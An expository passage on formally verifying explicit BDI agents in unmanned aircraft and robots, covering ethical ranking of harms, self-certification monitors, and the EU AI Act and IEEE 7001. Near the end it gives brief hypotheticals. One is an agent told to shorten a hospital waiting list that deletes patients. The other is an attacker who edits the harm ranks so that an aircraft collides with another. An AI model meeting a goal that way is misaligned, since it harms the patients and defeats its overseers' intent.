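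Both versions of the model were too optimistic, which only the comparison with the simulator revealed. An error of 109 feet doesn't matter at the longest range, where the margin is over 300 feet, but it could matter if a sensor detected the other aircraft later.

The checker, AJPF, found a fault that simulated flights had missed. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them, so it could hold two readings at once and approve a route that the aircraft lacked the fuel to fly. The simulated aircraft had always carried enough fuel, so the fault had no effect in those flights. AJPF found the fault in under six minutes and needed almost two hours to verify the corrected agent.

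One of the 23 properties is awkward for governance. It requires the agent to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete, even if it has concluded that this is impossible. Webster and colleagues verified that the agent does this, but acknowledge that letting it give up might be better. They also assume that a remote pilot can take control at any moment, but they leave this override to the rest of the aircraft, and none of the properties covers it.

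### Choosing the lesser harm

Rules give no guidance when every available action breaks one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that must reach a target near a hole while two people may be walking towards it. Before the robot moves, a "consequence engine" simulates each possible action. It keeps the actions with the least bad outcomes for the people and, of those, the ones with the least bad outcomes for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target. It may therefore bump into someone to stop them from falling into the hole.

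The order resembles the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which also put human safety first. Asimov ranked obedience above self-preservation, while this robot protects itself before pursuing its task.

In an earlier experiment with small physical robots, some of which played the people, the rescuer succeeded every time when there was one person to save. With two people, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid so that a model checker could search it. They proved that the robot always reaches its target, but could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person.

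Dennis and colleagues could prove only that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that this person has fallen into the hole. They proved this for each of the two people separately, although one would expect the robot sometimes to have to choose between them. They explain that in their setup, whenever both people were in danger, the hole happened to block the way to the second one. A robot that picked at random between equally good first moves would have given a different result. A reader who saw only the two formulas might wrongly conclude that the robot can always save everyone it can reach.

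Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gave an unmanned aircraft a ranked list of harms to use when its ordinary plans run out or fail. In one scenario, its brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of staff has strayed onto the airfield to the right. The agent asks a planner for routes, and the planner labels each with the harms it risks. A higher rank means a worse harm:

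| Route | Harms it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself, collision with runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself, collision with a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent first compares the worst harm on each route and considers lesser harms only to break a tie, so it turns left. If it had counted harms instead, it would have gone straight, since that route risks only one.

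Dennis and colleagues verified that such an agent does something unethical only when none of its options is more ethical, as judged by its own ranking and the planner's labels. In the prototype, programmers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a real planner overlooked a person on one route, it would give that route a better label than it deserved, and the proof would still hold.

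The ranking can be wrong too. The paper's program listing for the brake failure reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting the manned aircraft. By the paper's own definition, an agent with these ranks would continue straight on. This is probably a slip in the listing, because Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But an agent that really had the reversed ranks would pass the same check, since it would always choose the best option by its own ranking. Anyone who reads four lines of the program can spot the mistake, though someone does have to read them. The same mistake would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

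### Proofs as evidence for certification

Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. As Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), this is a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. The law treats a certified system as safe enough, but the system may still fail.

The safety case for a manned aircraft assumes a competent pilot. When an agent replaces the pilot, a proof about its choices could support the judgement that it is competent. Webster and colleagues suggest giving the regulator both the model checker's results and the comparisons with a flight simulator. They say that following the Rules of the Air would be only one piece of evidence. Dennis and Fisher write that aviation regulators often require mathematical proofs about aircraft software. But a proof that conventional software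 meets its specification is easier to judge than a proof that an agent can replace a pilot, because no specification of a good pilot exists.

None of these studies reports that a regulator has accepted a proof about a BDI agent's decisions. Webster and colleagues write only that their evidence "could be presented" to one. Several years later, Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, still found no clear path to certifying a vehicle that makes decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The closest thing to official support comes from the nuclear industry, where, according to *An Abstract Architecture*, staff of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write principles calling for autonomous components to be as transparent and verifiable as possible. These principles support the general approach but don't approve any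 particular proof.

The form of the evidence is another obstacle. Aviation standards typically require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A proof that the agent responds to every alert doesn't help estimate how often the sensor fails to raise one.

Certificates also go out of date. The usual process assumes that engineers can list all the hazards beforehand and that the list will stay the same, but a robot's parts wear out and its surroundings change. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose "self-certification", in which a system checks whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. To do this, the system needs a description of those bounds, an up-to-date description of its own parts, and monitors that compare the two. The system cannot issue itself a new certificate.

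Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1 send(status, user)

The "≤1" sets a deadline of one second. The aircraft's description of itself also includes the rule that the antenna works if and only if it can both send and receive. When a sensor reports that the antenna is damaged, the agent adds the belief that the antenna isn't working. A monitor infers that the aircraft can no longer send, and warns the agent that it is breaking the requirement. The agent might then find another way to communicate or make an emergency landing.

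The monitor's inference is invalid because, by the definition, an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as broken. Fisher and colleagues then let the agent consider whether the antenna can still send, so it might avoid an unnecessary landing. But the example still shows that the formulas in a self-certifying system need checking as much as the agent does. Engineers would initially have to write these monitors by hand, because safety documents are long and informal. The paper proposes an architecture but does not report a working system.

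### What current law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). They must also be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

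A BDI agent's log can contain more than Article 12 requires, because it records the beliefs and goals behind an event as well as the event itself. For Article 14, readable goals help with understanding, but engineers still have to build the stop button. Neither article requires an explicit architecture or a formal proof, so a neural network with adequate logs, instructions and controls can also comply.

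As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these articles from 2 August 2026 to systems it lists by use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The articles don't apply directly to unmanned aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to the laws for those sectors, so aviation law would apply first to Webster and colleagues' agent.

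IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to what BDI agents offer. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. The "why" button for Gwendolen agents provides the first ability, and the dry run proposed for the nuclear rover would provide part of the second. The standard measures how much people can find out about a system, so an agent could score highly and still make bad decisions.

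### Objections and replies

Much of law and ethics is hard to translate into formulas. Webster and colleagues admit that the Rules of the Air are imprecise and ambiguous, and that some of them depend on likelihood or on another pilot's intentions. Their formula for turns near an aerodrome uses a single belief, `told_otherwise`, to represent ground signals, instructions from a controller and the pattern of traffic. Ethics is even harder to formalise than law. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, write that there is no obvious way to implement the human understanding of ethical behaviour in a computer. Dennis and Fisher (2024) add that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a machine acts correctly.

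One can reply that formalising a rule exposes choices that people would otherwise leave to the pilot, such as which rule wins when two conflict. Regulators can then discuss those choices before an accident. This reply is good for rules such as the ban on taxiing without permission, where experts agree on what counts as a breach. It is weaker for the duty to take "all possible measures", because the formula covers only the measures that the designers built in.

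An agent's actions can match its goals perfectly even if the goals are bad. An agent that carries out a harmful order can satisfy compatibility, warrant, follow-through and success. Readable goals allow other people to object before the agent acts, but the harm isn't always apparent from the goal. An agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for example, could do so by deleting patients from it. A reviewer would also have to examine the agent's plans, or set limits that apply whatever the goal.

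The same readability helps an attacker. Someone who wanted the aircraft with the ranked harms to hit a manned aircraft could see which few numbers to change. Restricting access to the file and rerunning the checker after every change would help. But as the reversed listing shows, the check has to include fixed requirements, such as that the agent never chooses to endanger a person when it has a route that endangers nobody. If the attacker can also edit those requirements, the check offers no protection. An explicit agent still makes it easier to see what an intruder changed, once somebody compares the file with the approved version.

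The proofs also don't cover learned parts, such as a neural network that recognises other aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would verify the agent, analyse the control systems mathematically and test the hardware in realistic conditions. Each method suits the part it checks, and dividing the work this way narrows the search for the cause after an accident. But if most failures start in the learned parts, verifying the agent will prevent few of them.

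Finally, explicit agents may be too limited for the systems that most need governing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say they have not considered planning or learning in any detail, though they regard both as important to truly autonomous behaviour. Many of today's most capable agents rely on language models that write their own plans. A design like Nowaczyk's would still let people govern such a model's actions, such as payments or commands to motors, but not its reasons for proposing them.

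Regulators could also require an explicit decision-maker for particular jobs. This seems feasible for inspecting nuclear waste or flying between aerodromes, where experts can list most of the decisions that matter and already have rules for many of them. For an assistant that takes on any task its user describes, experts would have to decide which actions need rules without knowing what the tasks will be.
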